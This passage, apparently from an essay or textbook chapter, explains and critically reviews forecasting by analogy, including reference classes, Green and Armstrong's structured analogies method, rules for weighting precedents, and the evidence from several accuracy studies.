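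It therefore makes sense to have people write down their precedents separately before they talk. Suppose each of five people has a 30% chance of recalling a particular useful case. If their memories are independent, the chance that at least one of them recalls it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the other four follow the first speaker's suggestion, the chance stays close to 30%. For experts who trained together, it will be somewhere in between, which is a reason to include people from other fields. Otherwise, experts may draw mostly on fields close to their own. Kretz and Krawczyk report that in Dunbar's studies of microbiology laboratories, 98% of the analogies came from the same or a neighbouring field.

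The wording of the question also affects which precedents people name. People asked "What does this new coronavirus remind you of?" will tend to name other coronaviruses. It's better to leave out the name and place and describe how the situation works, as in "Which diseases spread from person to person before anyone could tell who was infected, and what stopped them?" If nobody knows yet whether the new virus spreads that way, people can search once assuming it does and once assuming it doesn't. Catrambone and Holyoak's rewording of the ray puzzle gives this advice some support, although they combined it with other changes.

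Forecasters should also decide which cases qualify before they look at how those cases ended. Otherwise they can easily find reasons to leave out cases that contradict the forecast they expect to make. Sometimes the definition of the class includes the outcome. All three pandemics that the experts in 1976 knew well had spread around the world, but a virus that hadn't spread would not have been called a pandemic. To estimate the chance that the Fort Dix virus would spread, they needed a class such as "new influenza viruses that passed between people", whether or not those viruses went on to spread widely.

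Leaving out the cases where nothing notable happened can distort a forecast badly. Suppose 40 outbreaks began the same way and four became pandemics, a rate of 10%. A forecaster who remembers all four pandemics but only six of the 36 outbreaks that died out will have a list of ten cases and see a rate of 40%. Adding more remembered cases won't fix this if people remember only the dramatic ones. When the records of minor cases are incomplete, the forecaster can at least say that the true rate is probably lower than the rate on the list.

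A database makes it easier to find cases that nobody remembers. Goodwin and colleagues used American sales records for 97 electronic products to forecast how new products would sell. After screening, they used 23 products launched before 1995 as precedents to forecast sales of 21 later ones. Errors were large with every method, but averaging several precedents gave more accurate forecasts than relying on the single most similar one. Using more than five or six helped little. A longer list averages out the peculiarities of individual products, but it also brings in products less similar to the target.

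Their screening shows how hard it is to keep outcomes out of the selection. They dropped some older products because their unusual sales patterns gave senseless results in the forecasting formula, and argued that a manager would do the same. But the manager can't know whether the new product will also have an unusual sales pattern. Dropping these products makes past sales look more regular than they were, so a range based on the rest is likely to be too narrow.

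A language model can extend the search beyond the database and the experts' memories, since its training text covers far more history than a few people could read. The request should still describe causes instead of names, and ask explicitly for cases that ended in different ways and cases that came to nothing. The model's suggestions may well lean towards famous events, because people write much more about them than about minor ones. Someone also has to check each suggestion against a reliable source, because language models sometimes invent cases or get details wrong. It is safest to treat the output as a list of leads and ignore how often a case appears.

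### When two good lists disagree

Even careful forecasters can end up with different lists of precedents, because every case belongs to many classes. This is the *reference class problem*. Goodwin and colleagues give an example from satellite television. To forecast subscriptions from 1994 to 1999, Bass and colleagues asked managers whether growth would look more like that of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Either choice was defensible, because satellite television required new equipment, like colour television, and charged a subscription, like cable.

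The forecasters used the Bass model, a standard formula for the spread of new products:

new buyers in a year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × number of people who have not yet bought

Here p is people's tendency to buy without being influenced by others, and q is the influence of earlier buyers. A product that isn't on sale yet has no data for estimating these values, so forecasters borrow them from precedents.

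The formula provides no way to choose between lists of precedents, but the choice can matter a lot, as some invented values show. In a market of 10 million households, if one list gives p = 0.15 and q = 0.05, the model predicts 1.5 million buyers in the first year and about 1.34 million in the second, so sales fall from the start. If the other list gives p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, the model predicts 200,000 buyers in the first year and about 274,000 in the second, so sales rise.

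*The Outside View's Domain*, an online dialogue in the style of Plato, sets out two responses to such disagreements. The character Plato argues that death is like sleep, from which people wake, so the dead must return to life. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which doesn't relight itself after burning out. Plato replies that if people are allowed to argue about the reference class, software managers will say that their project belongs with those that finished on time.

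Phaecrinon thinks the outside view works for tasks that people have done many times under similar conditions, such as writing textbooks. When people can't agree on what a new case resembles, he takes that as a sign that no reference class will predict it well. He would rather argue about the case's internal workings, because claims about causes can at least be tested.

Plato's worry is a good reason to decide in advance on a rule for including cases. Phaecrinon is right that this doesn't settle which rule to choose, but arguments about causes don't guarantee a good forecast either. Kahneman's curriculum team knew their project in detail, and their estimate of how long it would take was still wrong by years.

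If neither list is clearly better, the company can make a forecast from each and report both. Averaging them would hide the disagreement and could produce a sales pattern that fits neither list. In the invented example, the first-year forecasts are 1.5 million and 200,000 buyers, far enough apart that a company able to delay its larger investments could wait for the first year's sales to show which list was closer.

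## Turning a list of precedents into a forecast

Suppose a bus company expects a strike and has found five good precedents, which ended in three different ways. Neustadt and May's lists would help its managers examine each case, but the managers would still have to decide what to predict. In the structured analogies method, which Green and Armstrong set out in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), an administrator derives the forecast by applying a fixed rule to experts' answers.

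Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay claim and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They had found no earlier evidence on how to structure forecasting by analogy, so they started with a simple procedure that experts could do quickly. Experts who worked alone took a median of 30 minutes.

### Describing the target case

The administrator first writes a short description of the target case and, where possible, lists the ways it could end. The descriptions in the study were at most two pages long and gave three to six possible outcomes. For the takeover, experts chose among a complete failure of the bid, a purchase of the mobile phone business alone, a takeover at about the offered price of $43 a share, and a takeover at a substantially higher price.

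Fixing the outcomes in advance stops experts from drawing lessons as vague as "takeovers like this get messy", which fits almost any result. But if the list is incomplete, some precedents won't match any outcome on it. In the dam dispute, the options were that the upstream country would release more water, the downstream country would bomb the dam, or the downstream country would declare war. An expert who thought of a precedent in which the ministers talked all day and agreed on nothing would have to leave it out or force it into the wrong category. Adding a "none of these" option would solve the problem.

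A one-sided description could also steer experts towards precedents that suit whoever wrote it. Green and Armstrong therefore advise the administrator to consult unbiased experts, or experts with opposing biases.

They disguised the conflicts that had already happened so that experts wouldn't remember the outcome, and discarded eight responses from experts who recognised the case anyway. A disguise might also help when nobody knows the outcome yet, because it removes the names and places that bring superficially similar cases to mind. But it also prevents experts from using what they know about the particular people involved.

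### Collecting and rating the precedents

Next the administrator recruits people who are likely to know about similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five, and in their later guide in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) they suggest about ten. Several experts can fill the gaps in one another's memories, but it is hard to know in advance who will remember anything useful. Experts in the study tried to use the method on a conflict 141 times, and 44 of those attempts produced no precedent.

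Each expert lists as many precedents as possible before considering how similar they are. Green and Armstrong suspect that people otherwise stop searching once they find a case that supports the forecast they already had in mind. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials thought the British port of Milford Haven was the most comparable site and looked no further. Stewart and Leschine pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. One spill doesn't prove that Eastport would have had one too, but looking at older ports as well would have given officials a longer record to go on.

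Experts then write down the main similarities and differences between each precedent and the target case, much as Neustadt and May recommend, and rate the precedent's similarity from 0 (no similarity) through 5 ("similar") to 10 (high similarity). Because experts rate the precedents after listing them, they have less reason to drop a case early for seeming a poor match. Writing out the differences also makes it harder to give a high rating based on a first impression.

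The last task for the experts is to match each precedent's outcome to one of the outcomes on the administrator's list. One completed questionnaire shows how much judgement this takes. An expert with more than 20 years' experience of managing conflicts listed three precedents for the takeover:

- a bank takeover, rated 8, which the expert matched to a takeover at about the offered price
- a merger of government agencies, rated 4, which the expert matched to a takeover at a much higher price
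- a merger of two facilities, rated 3, which the expert matched to a purchase of the mobile business alone

The expert noted that the government had ordered the agencies to merge. A higher share price has no clear counterpart in that case. Green and Armstrong suggest that future research could test whether checking the facts of well-documented precedents and correcting such matches improves the forecasts.

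### Why someone else draws the conclusion

Green and Armstrong assume that experts know useful things but are unreliable at combining complicated information, so they have an administrator combine the experts' answers using a rule. If the administrator chooses the rule beforehand, anyone who applies it to the same answers will get the same forecast.

They also asked the experts for their own predictions, which made it possible to check the assumption. In 22 cases the expert's prediction contradicted the outcomes of the expert's own precedents, so some experts had evidently predicted what they would have predicted without the exercise. These predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

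When an administrator derives the forecast from the experts' precedents, the precedents have to affect the result. But experts can still start from the conclusion, as Bundy did in his memorandum on Vietnam. Someone who is sure that a union will strike can give the nearest strike a 9 for similarity, and under some rules that rating determines the forecast. The questionnaire in the study made this easy because experts gave their ratings and their prediction on the same page. To reduce the risk, an administrator could collect the ratings before asking for a prediction, or have a different expert rate the precedents.

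Experts sometimes have a good reason to depart from their precedents. If the union's leader resigned yesterday and nothing similar happened in the past disputes, a mechanical rule would leave the news out of the forecast. An expert can't express this doubt by lowering all the ratings, because halving every rating leaves the same precedent rated highest and the proportions between the ratings unchanged.

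### The rule in the experiment

Green and Armstrong used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated precedent as that expert's forecast. If two precedents tied, they used the outcome with the most support across all of the expert's precedents. In the takeover questionnaire, the bank takeover had the highest rating, so the forecast was a takeover at about the offered price, and the two mergers did not affect it.

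Under this rule, each expert's forecast comes from one case, however many the expert lists. Another precedent changes the forecast only if it gets the highest rating or affects a tie. A longer list can still help because it gives the expert more candidates to choose from, and people are better at judging a match than at recalling the best one. However, the forecast is equally firm whether the best match is rated 3 or 9.

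Of the 97 forecasts that came from experts' precedents, 53 came from experts who had listed only one precedent and so had nothing to weigh.

The 2017 guide adds a step in which the administrator takes the outcome of each expert's top-rated precedent and chooses the most common one. This combines the views of several people, but each of them still contributes only one precedent. If four of ten experts' top precedents ended in a settlement, three in a short strike and three in a long one, the forecast is a settlement, even though six of the ten ended in a strike. If the four experts all thought of the same famous settlement, that case is also counted four times.

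In the 2004 experiment, Green and Armstrong scored each expert's forecast separately, so their main result applies to individual experts. A panel that voted might have done better or worse.

### Four rules applied to one dispute

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A city's bus drivers want a 9% pay rise, the company has offered 4%, and the union has voted to strike in three weeks. The administrator lists three possible outcomes: a settlement without a strike, a strike of up to two weeks, and a longer strike. One expert supplies five precedents.

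| Precedent | Similarity rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tram drivers in the same city | 9 | Settlement |
| Bus drivers in a neighbouring city | 7 | Short strike |
| Airport baggage handlers | 6 | Long strike |
| Refuse collectors in the neighbouring city | 5 | Short strike |
| Train drivers across the country | 3 | Short strike |

Under Green and Armstrong's rule the forecast is a settlement, because the tram dispute has the highest rating. If the administrator goes by the majority instead, the forecast is a short strike, which is how three of the five disputes ended.

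A third possibility is to use all the ratings as weights:

P(outcome k) = sum of the ratings of precedents that ended in k ÷ sum of all the ratings

The ratings add up to 30. The only settlement has a rating of 9, so its probability is 9/30, or 30%. The three short strikes have ratings of 7, 5 and 3, which gives 15/30, or 50%. That leaves 6/30, or 20%, for a long strike.

The plain base rate is the share of precedents that ended in each outcome, regardless of their ratings. In this list, it is 20% for a settlement, 60% for a short strike and 20% for a long one.

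| Rule | Settlement | Short strike | Long strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated precedent | Forecast | | |
| Majority outcome | | Forecast | |
| Similarity-weighted share | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Plain base rate | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A manager who relied on the top-rated precedent might make no plans for a strike, while the weighted share puts the chance of one at 70%. The top-rated rule is also more sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the expert lowers the rating of the tram dispute from 9 to 6, the neighbouring bus dispute becomes the top-rated precedent and the forecast switches to a short strike, while the weighted probability of a settlement only falls from 30% to 22%.

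### Choosing between the rules

Three of these rules are versions of one formula, in which the administrator raises every rating to some power before adding them up. With a power of 0, every precedent counts equally and the result is the base rate. A power of 1 gives the weighted share. Higher powers give more weight to the closest match, until the result is the same as taking the top-rated precedent alone. In the bus dispute, squaring the ratings makes a settlement (40.5%) and a short strike (41.5%) almost equally likely, and cubing them puts a settlement ahead, at 51% to 34%.

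The administrator can't tell from a 0-to-10 scale which power is right. An expert who rates one dispute 6 and another 3 thinks the first is more similar, but probably hasn't considered whether it should count exactly twice as much. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) propose estimating the similarity measure from the data. An administrator with hundreds of past disputes could check which weights would have predicted them best, but five disputes are far too few for this.

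*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives a more formal argument for some form of weighting by similarity. It starts from a condition on how people combine evidence. If one set of cases suggests a 30% chance of a strike and another suggests 50%, someone who sees both sets should arrive at a figure somewhere in between. The paper shows that anyone whose beliefs always meet this condition must be taking a similarity-weighted average over past cases.

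The condition, though plausible, fails when the two sets together reveal something that neither reveals alone, such as a trend. If strikes followed 10% of disputes in one decade and 30% in the next, a forecaster might reasonably expect more than 30% in the decade after. A weighted average can't produce that forecast because it can't fall outside the range of the cases it averages.

Green and Armstrong's forecasts were more accurate when they used only the top-rated precedent. This rule, which they had chosen in advance, was right 46% of the time, while four ways of using all 210 precedents that had both a rating and a matched outcome were right 39–40% of the time. One plausible reason is that they had told the experts to list precedents without considering similarity. The lists would then contain many weak cases, which could outweigh the good ones when all were counted.

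But two of the four alternatives were at a disadvantage, because they split each expert's forecast between several outcomes in proportion to the ratings. Suppose a settlement has a 60% chance and a strike 40%. Always predicting a settlement will be right 60% of the time, while splitting the forecast 60/40 will score only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, on average. Counting correct forecasts therefore penalises probabilities even when they are exactly right. The other two alternatives, which used the most common outcome and the highest total rating, did not have this disadvantage.

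A later comparison has the same problem. Green (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, used a rule to turn the experts' precedents into probabilities and found them no more skilful than forecasts of a single outcome. He measured skill by absolute error, which he thought came closer to what decision makers care about. Under that score, too, a forecaster does best on average by putting 100% on the most likely outcome. A bus company deciding how much cash to hold in reserve would still want to know whether the chance of a long strike is 20% or close to zero.

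Even with weights, a forecaster can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the refuse collectors in the neighbouring city walked out in support of the bus drivers there. The two strikes are then one event, which has contributed 12 of the 30 points. Dropping the refuse collectors' strike lowers the chance of a short strike from 50% to 40% and raises the chance of a settlement from 30% to 36%.

The formula can also produce forecasts that are far too certain when the list is short. If none of the five disputes had ended in a long strike, it would give a long strike a 0% chance. If an expert lists only one precedent, it gives that precedent's outcome a 100% chance.

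A base rate from a proper reference class can correct some of this. Suppose official records cover 200 disputes in which a transport union voted to strike. Of these, 140 ended in a settlement without a strike, 46 in a short strike and 14 in a long one, so the base rates are 70%, 23% and 7%. Strikes make up four of the expert's five precedents but only 30% of the records, perhaps because people remember strikes better than settlements.

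The administrator can combine the expert's ratings with the records by treating the records as one more precedent with its own weight. If that weight is 30, equal to the expert's ratings combined, the chance of a settlement is (9 + 30 × 0.7) ÷ 60, or 50%. The result also depends on how closely the expert's precedents match the current case. If every rating were only a third as high, the ratings would add up to 10, and the chance would be (3 + 21) ÷ 40, or 60%, which is closer to the 70% in the records. The weight of 30 is also a judgement, but other people can see it and dispute it.

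### When experts make the final forecast

In the variant called *semi-structured analogies*, experts list and rate their precedents as before and then make the final forecast themselves. The administrator doesn't use the ratings or the outcomes. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 20 experts to use this version to predict the results of two government programmes in an EU country. One offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety.

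The variant is attractive here because the questions asked for quantities, such as the percentage of eligible students who would buy a laptop, rather than a choice from a short list of outcomes. The precedents may also need adjusting, since an earlier programme that paid half as much would probably have attracted fewer students. An expert can allow for that in the final forecast, and needs to remember only roughly how the earlier programme turned out.

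The variant no longer ensures that the precedents affect the forecast. An expert can list three programmes in which about 20% of people took part and then predict 70%, just as experts in Green and Armstrong's study contradicted their own precedents. If the forecast is wrong, nobody can tell whether the precedents were poor or the expert ignored them. Two experts with identical lists and ratings can also give different forecasts without explaining why.

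The experts in this study recalled about one precedent each on average, and some recalled none, so there was little to combine, whoever did the combining. The precedents' average rating was 7 out of 10.

The administrator can also use a fixed rule to forecast a quantity, by averaging the precedents' results, weighted by their ratings. If a programme rated 8 reached 60% of those eligible and one rated 4 reached 30%, the forecast is (8 × 60 + 4 × 30) ÷ 12, or 50%. The administrator can also adjust for known differences. Armstrong and Green describe a study of film revenues by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in which raters chose similar films from a database and rated their similarity. The forecasts from these films could then be adjusted for advertising spending and for whether the new film was a sequel.

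The online textbook notes *Judgmental forecasts* describe a compromise in which experts make a separate forecast from each precedent and a facilitator combines them by a set rule, possibly a weighted average. An expert might say that the programme that reached 30% would have reached 40% with the larger payment. The combined forecast then rises from 50% to (8 × 60 + 4 × 40) ÷ 12, or about 53%, and anyone who thinks the adjustment is too large can see how much it changed the result.

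An administrator can also collect the expert's own forecast alongside the one from the rule, as Green and Armstrong did. When the two differ, the expert can explain why. News that the union's leader has just resigned would be a good reason to depart from the rule, but a general feeling that this dispute is different would not.

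## How accurate these forecasts have been

The main test of structured analogies is Green and Armstrong's experiment on eight real conflicts, published in 2007. Experts listed and rated precedents, and when only the top-rated precedent was used to make the forecast, they were right 46% of the time. Experts who used unaided judgement, with no prescribed method, were right 32% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Much of the later case for the method relies on these results.

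Green and Armstrong searched databases and wrote to two mailing lists with 857 members in total, but found only one relevant earlier study. In it, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Estimates were generally too optimistic, but less so among people who had first thought of similar situations, and these people were twice as likely to finish earlier than they had predicted. In a marketing study, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller (1993) used a structured form of analogy to forecast sales of two products during promotions, and did no better than an expert buyer.

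### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong recruited experts by email, mostly through professional mailing lists. Some experts received only a description of a conflict and a list of possible outcomes, while others also received the questionnaire about precedents. Five people who knew how the conflicts had ended rated how well each possible outcome matched the real one. A forecast counted as correct if it picked the outcome with the highest median rating.

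The table gives the results for each conflict. The last column comes from students' role-plays of the same conflicts. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) compared these role-plays with game theorists' forecasts.

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Student role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
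| Hostile takeover of a phone company | 25% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| Sports players' pay claim | 25% | 18% | 57% | 60% |
| Employee's downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% | 60% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% | 59% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Standoff over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay claim | 33% | 73% | 57% | 82% |
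| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | | 106 | 97 | 105 |

Structured analogies beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong used a permutation test to judge whether luck could explain this. If the method made no difference, each of the eight gaps in accuracy would be equally likely to favour either approach, giving 2⁸, or 256, equally likely patterns. Only 11 of those patterns (4.3%) give analogies an average advantage at least as large as the real one. The test counts only advantages in the direction they had predicted. Also counting equally large advantages for unaided judgement would double the figure to 8.6%, which is weaker but still some evidence that the result wasn't luck.

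The advantage also varied widely between conflicts. The gain from analogies was 42 points in the dam dispute and 39 in the players' pay claim, but it averaged under five points across the other six conflicts. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better. With only eight conflicts, one or two with well-known parallels can account for most of the overall advantage.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The longer questionnaire drew fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been keener or better informed than those who only had to tick a box. Green and Armstrong thought random assignment unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But random assignment is meant to make the two groups alike, which matters just as much when everyone is an expert.

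The "unaided" group is also mixed, because 44 of its 106 forecasts came from experts who had received the questionnaire about precedents but couldn't think of any. In the takeover and the dam dispute, every unaided forecast came from such experts. The biggest gap in the table, 42 points in the dam dispute, is therefore between experts who could think of a precedent and experts who couldn't. Nobody knows what the experts who could would have predicted without the questionnaire.

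A fairer comparison keeps all the experts in the group they started in, whether or not they recalled any precedents. The published tables allow this for the six conflicts that had both kinds of expert. Experts asked for precedents were right about 43% of the time, and experts asked for an unaided forecast about 32%. This 11-point gap is slightly larger than the 10-point gap under Green and Armstrong's own grouping for the same six conflicts. Their unusual grouping therefore did not create the advantage, although the uneven response to their invitations might have.

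### Experts who recalled more

Accuracy rose with the number of precedents an expert could list. Experts who recalled none were right 34% of the time, those with one precedent 38%, and those with two or more 56%. Forecasts were also right more often when the experts or someone close to them had lived through the top-rated precedent (49%) than when they knew it only second-hand (37%).

In Green and Armstrong's study, the most accurate experts had at least two precedents and direct experience of the closest one. They were right 60% of the time, against 39% for the rest.

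The average is based on 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, or about three per conflict. Because each conflict has equal weight, changing one answer in a conflict with three forecasts moves the average by about four percentage points.

The more serious problem is that the experts in this group selected themselves. Green and Armstrong asked everyone for as many precedents as possible, then sorted people by what they wrote. Someone who lists three disputes from personal experience may know more about that kind of dispute or may be trying harder, and either could improve the forecast even if the precedents didn't help. The figure therefore doesn't show that an expert who can think of only one precedent would forecast better after finding another.

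Some of the data count against the idea that these were just better experts. People with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than people with less, and those who rated their own experience of similar conflicts highly also did worse. Experts who recalled nothing did about as well as those who had never received the questionnaire, which would be surprising if recalling nothing were a sign of a weak forecaster. But years of experience are a poor measure of effort or of knowledge of one particular kind of dispute, so these data don't settle the question.

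An experiment could settle whether listing more precedents improves forecasts by telling half the experts to stop after one and urging the other half to list three. An easier check is to compare forecasts based on each expert's top-rated precedent with forecasts based on the one that expert wrote down first. If longer lists help by supplying a better top-rated precedent, the forecasts based on top-rated precedents should be more accurate.

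A company could still use the result by giving more weight to experts who list several cases from their own experience, even without knowing why they are more accurate. But it would have to invite a lot of people, since only 23 of the 141 attempts to use the method, or about one in six, met both conditions.

These percentages measure accuracy but not calibration, which one expert's completed questionnaire on the takeover suggests would be worth testing. The expert forecast a takeover at about the offered price and saw almost no chance that more time would change that forecast. The bidder, Alltel, bought only the mobile phone business, which was the outcome of the precedent the expert had rated lowest. Experts, including this one, made 12 forecasts based on precedents for the takeover, and one was right.

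### Role-play on the same conflicts

Role-play was more accurate than structured analogies in seven of the eight conflicts, and in the dam dispute the two were about equally accurate. For the role-play, each student received a description of the conflict and one of the roles, and the students then interacted until they reached a decision, which was used as the forecast.

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), a doctoral thesis, reported earlier results from this research. Structured analogies were right 45% of the time and role-plays 62%, while game theorists and unaided experts were right about one time in three. The 41 experts made 60 forecasts alone with structured analogies and 96 with unaided judgement, and 21 game theorists made 98. The role-plays took 492 participants to produce 105 forecasts, nearly five people for each. The thesis does not independently confirm the later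 article, because both draw on the same research programme and the same number of conflicts.

People familiar with conflicts had expected a different order of accuracy. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences to predict each method's accuracy. The median estimates from 77 people were 50% for game theorists, who scored 31% in the 2005 comparison, and 40% for role-play with novices.

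Armstrong and Green think role-play works because the parties to a conflict react to each other many times, and nobody can follow all those moves in their head. A precedent shows the result of other people's moves, which may have gone differently for reasons that don't apply here. On this evidence, a government that wants to know how a neighbour will respond to its dam should consider hiring students to role-play the dispute before it collects precedents, or do both. Role-play doesn't help with questions that don't involve a small set of opposing parties, such as how many people will buy a new product.

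In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), students who made unaided forecasts from the descriptions were right 29% of the time, almost as often as unaided experts. Green and Armstrong then gave 52 students one of two questions. Half picked the most likely outcome. The other half were asked an outside-view version of the question, in which they imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each way. Both groups were right 33% of the time. The second group had no actual cases to count, so they were probably making the same guess in a different format. If the outside view helps, it must be because forecasters use the record of past cases, not because of how the question is worded.

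### Two government programmes

In the conflict experiment, experts chose from a list. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked for quantities with ranges, so their study is the best evidence on whether recalling precedents makes people less overconfident. It had five questions about the laptop subsidy and the internet safety course. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and 20 used semi-structured analogies, the variant that leaves the final forecast to the experts. Ten used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The remaining five met as a group.

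Every expert gave a single best estimate and a 90% prediction interval. To compare questions with different units, the researchers used the percentage error:

percentage error = |forecast − actual value| ÷ actual value × 100

The columns on the right of the table show how many of the 20 intervals in each group contained the true value. If the experts had been well calibrated, each number would be close to 18.

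| Question | Actual value | Error, unaided | Error, with analogies | Intervals that held, unaided | Intervals that held, with analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Weeks until half had taken part | 3.5 | 214.3% | 145.7% | 8 | 4 |
| Parents who were trained | 52.2% | 46.9% | 40.8% | 6 | 8 |
| Parents who were certified | 31.3% | 56.2% | 44.1% | 6 | 9 |
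| Parents who took up broadband | 15% | 146.0% | 190.7% | 5 | 3 |
| Average error, or total intervals | | 95.0% | 87.0% | 38 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The average error fell from 95% to 87%, an improvement of 8.4%. Analogies did better on three questions and worse on two.

The improvement comes entirely from the question about weeks. Without that question, the average error is 65.2% for unaided judgement and 72.3% with analogies, so analogies do worse. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is small, so a forecast that is off by 7.5 weeks when the true value is 3.5 weeks has an error of 214%. On the other four questions, unaided experts missed by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and experts with analogies by 18.9.

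On the question about weeks, unaided experts with less expertise missed by 12 weeks on average, while those with more missed by only two. With analogies, both groups missed by about five weeks. Recalling an earlier programme may have kept the less experienced people from guessing wildly but pulled the more experienced ones away from good estimates. That pattern would make sense, but it comes from one question put to 40 people divided into four small groups.

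The Delphi experts' first-round forecasts indicate how much luck could be involved. These forecasts were also unaided, since the experts had not yet seen anybody else's answers, and their average error was about 76%. The two unaided groups thus differed by 19 points, so the eight-point difference between unaided judgement and analogies means very little.

On calibration the result is clearer. Only 38 of 100 intervals held the true value without analogies, and 36 of 100 with them. Both groups were badly overconfident, and thinking about precedents did nothing to help. (The paper takes the low rate as a sign that the unaided experts were uncertain. An expert who felt uncertain would have given a wide range, and wide ranges catch the true value more often.)

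The experts may have had too few precedents for the method to work. Most had one precedent or none, so their lists gave them no reason to widen their ranges. On the broadband question, the average miss with analogies was 28.6 points. The true value was 15%, so no forecast could be more than 15 points too low, and many must have been far too high. A list with even one programme that hardly anybody joined might have led some experts to extend their ranges downwards.

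### The group that met for dinner

The five experts who worked together did far better than everyone else. With a facilitator, they listed and rated precedents individually, then discussed them until they agreed on a forecast. Between them they had three precedents for the laptop programme and four for the parents' course. Their average error was 43.3%, and four of their five intervals contained the true value.

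All five had high expertise. Before the discussion, their individual forecasts had an average error of about 64%, compared with 87% for the 20 experts who used analogies alone. So roughly half of the group's lead came from who its members were.

Some of the remaining improvement comes from combining forecasts, which reduces error even when nobody learns anything. The paper compares the error of one group forecast with the average error of individuals. Suppose two experts predict that 40% and 60% of parents will be trained, and the true figure is 52%. Their errors are 12 and 8 points, an average of 10, but the average of their forecasts is off by only 2. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average individual error, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the forecasts. A fair test of the discussion would compare the agreed forecast with a plain average of the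 five forecasts people brought to it.

Individually, these five experts were as overconfident as the others, with 8 of their 25 intervals (32%) containing the true value. After they pooled their precedents, four out of five intervals did. Seeing several outcomes side by side could well have this effect, as we would expect from the argument about single precedents. But five intervals is a tiny sample. A group whose intervals contained the true value only half the time would still have a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right. The published tables also don't give the widths of the intervals, and a group can always capture the true value by making its intervals uselessly wide.

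### A space mission

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami repeated the comparison with more groups. They gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to choose, from five options, the share of its scientific objectives it would achieve. They also asked two yes-or-no questions, which everyone got right. The students first answered unaided, in five minutes. Two days later they spent 15 minutes on semi-structured analogies, and five days after that they met in groups of six or seven.

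The paper reports that 22.64% of students were right unaided and 27.27% with analogies, and describes this as an improvement of about 20%. The first figure is 12 out of 53 students. The second fits 12 out of 44, although the paper reports 45 participants. So the same number of students answered correctly each time, and the percentage rose because fewer students came to the second session. If the absent students had all been wrong the first time, the percentage could have risen without anyone who attended both sessions changing from a wrong answer to a right one. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

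Any gain could also have come from extra thought, since everyone had already considered the mission once before using analogies and had three times as long the second time. To separate the effect of the analogies from that of the extra thought, half the students would have had to make their second attempt without analogies too.

The groups were right 57.14% of the time, which matches four groups out of seven, though the paper mentions eight. This is a large rise and agrees with the restaurant experiment, but it is based on only seven answers to one question. If each group had the same 27% chance as an individual student, four or more of the seven would be right about 9% of the time. The groups also had internet access and much more time than the individuals, so the analogies are only one of several possible reasons for the rise.

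Green and Armstrong found no benefit from pooling precedents, although the other two studies suggest that people should pool them. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts who discussed the problem with others were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%, even though the first group claimed more experience and spent longer on the task. The form of collaboration may explain why the studies differ. Green and Armstrong left it up to the experts, who may have spoken only briefly with a colleague, whereas the other two studies had people go through their precedents together and agree on an answer.

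### Teaching the method

A company might prefer to teach its staff about analogies once and let them use them when useful. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, ran a nine-month forecasting tournament in which 314 people from one EU country signed up to answer 14 questions about world events. Everyone received 40 minutes of training in biases and probability. A randomly chosen half received another 20 minutes, with eight on structured analogies and 12 on decomposition, which means splitting a forecast into parts.

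The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

The group with extra training scored slightly better. Its median score was −0.437, against −0.252 for the others, on a scale where zero is average and negative is better than average. A larger share of the group also stayed in the top quarter throughout, 22 out of 109 compared with 14 out of 86, but that difference could easily be chance.

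Random assignment makes this a stronger design than the earlier studies, but many people left. If the two groups started the same size, about 71 people dropped out of the group with standard training and about 48 out of the other. People who are forecasting badly have more reason to quit, and if they do, the scores of those who remain no longer reflect the training alone. The study also can't separate any benefit of the eight minutes on analogies from that of the 12 minutes on decomposition. People who attended the lesson may not have listed any precedents afterwards.

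### Larger sets of cases

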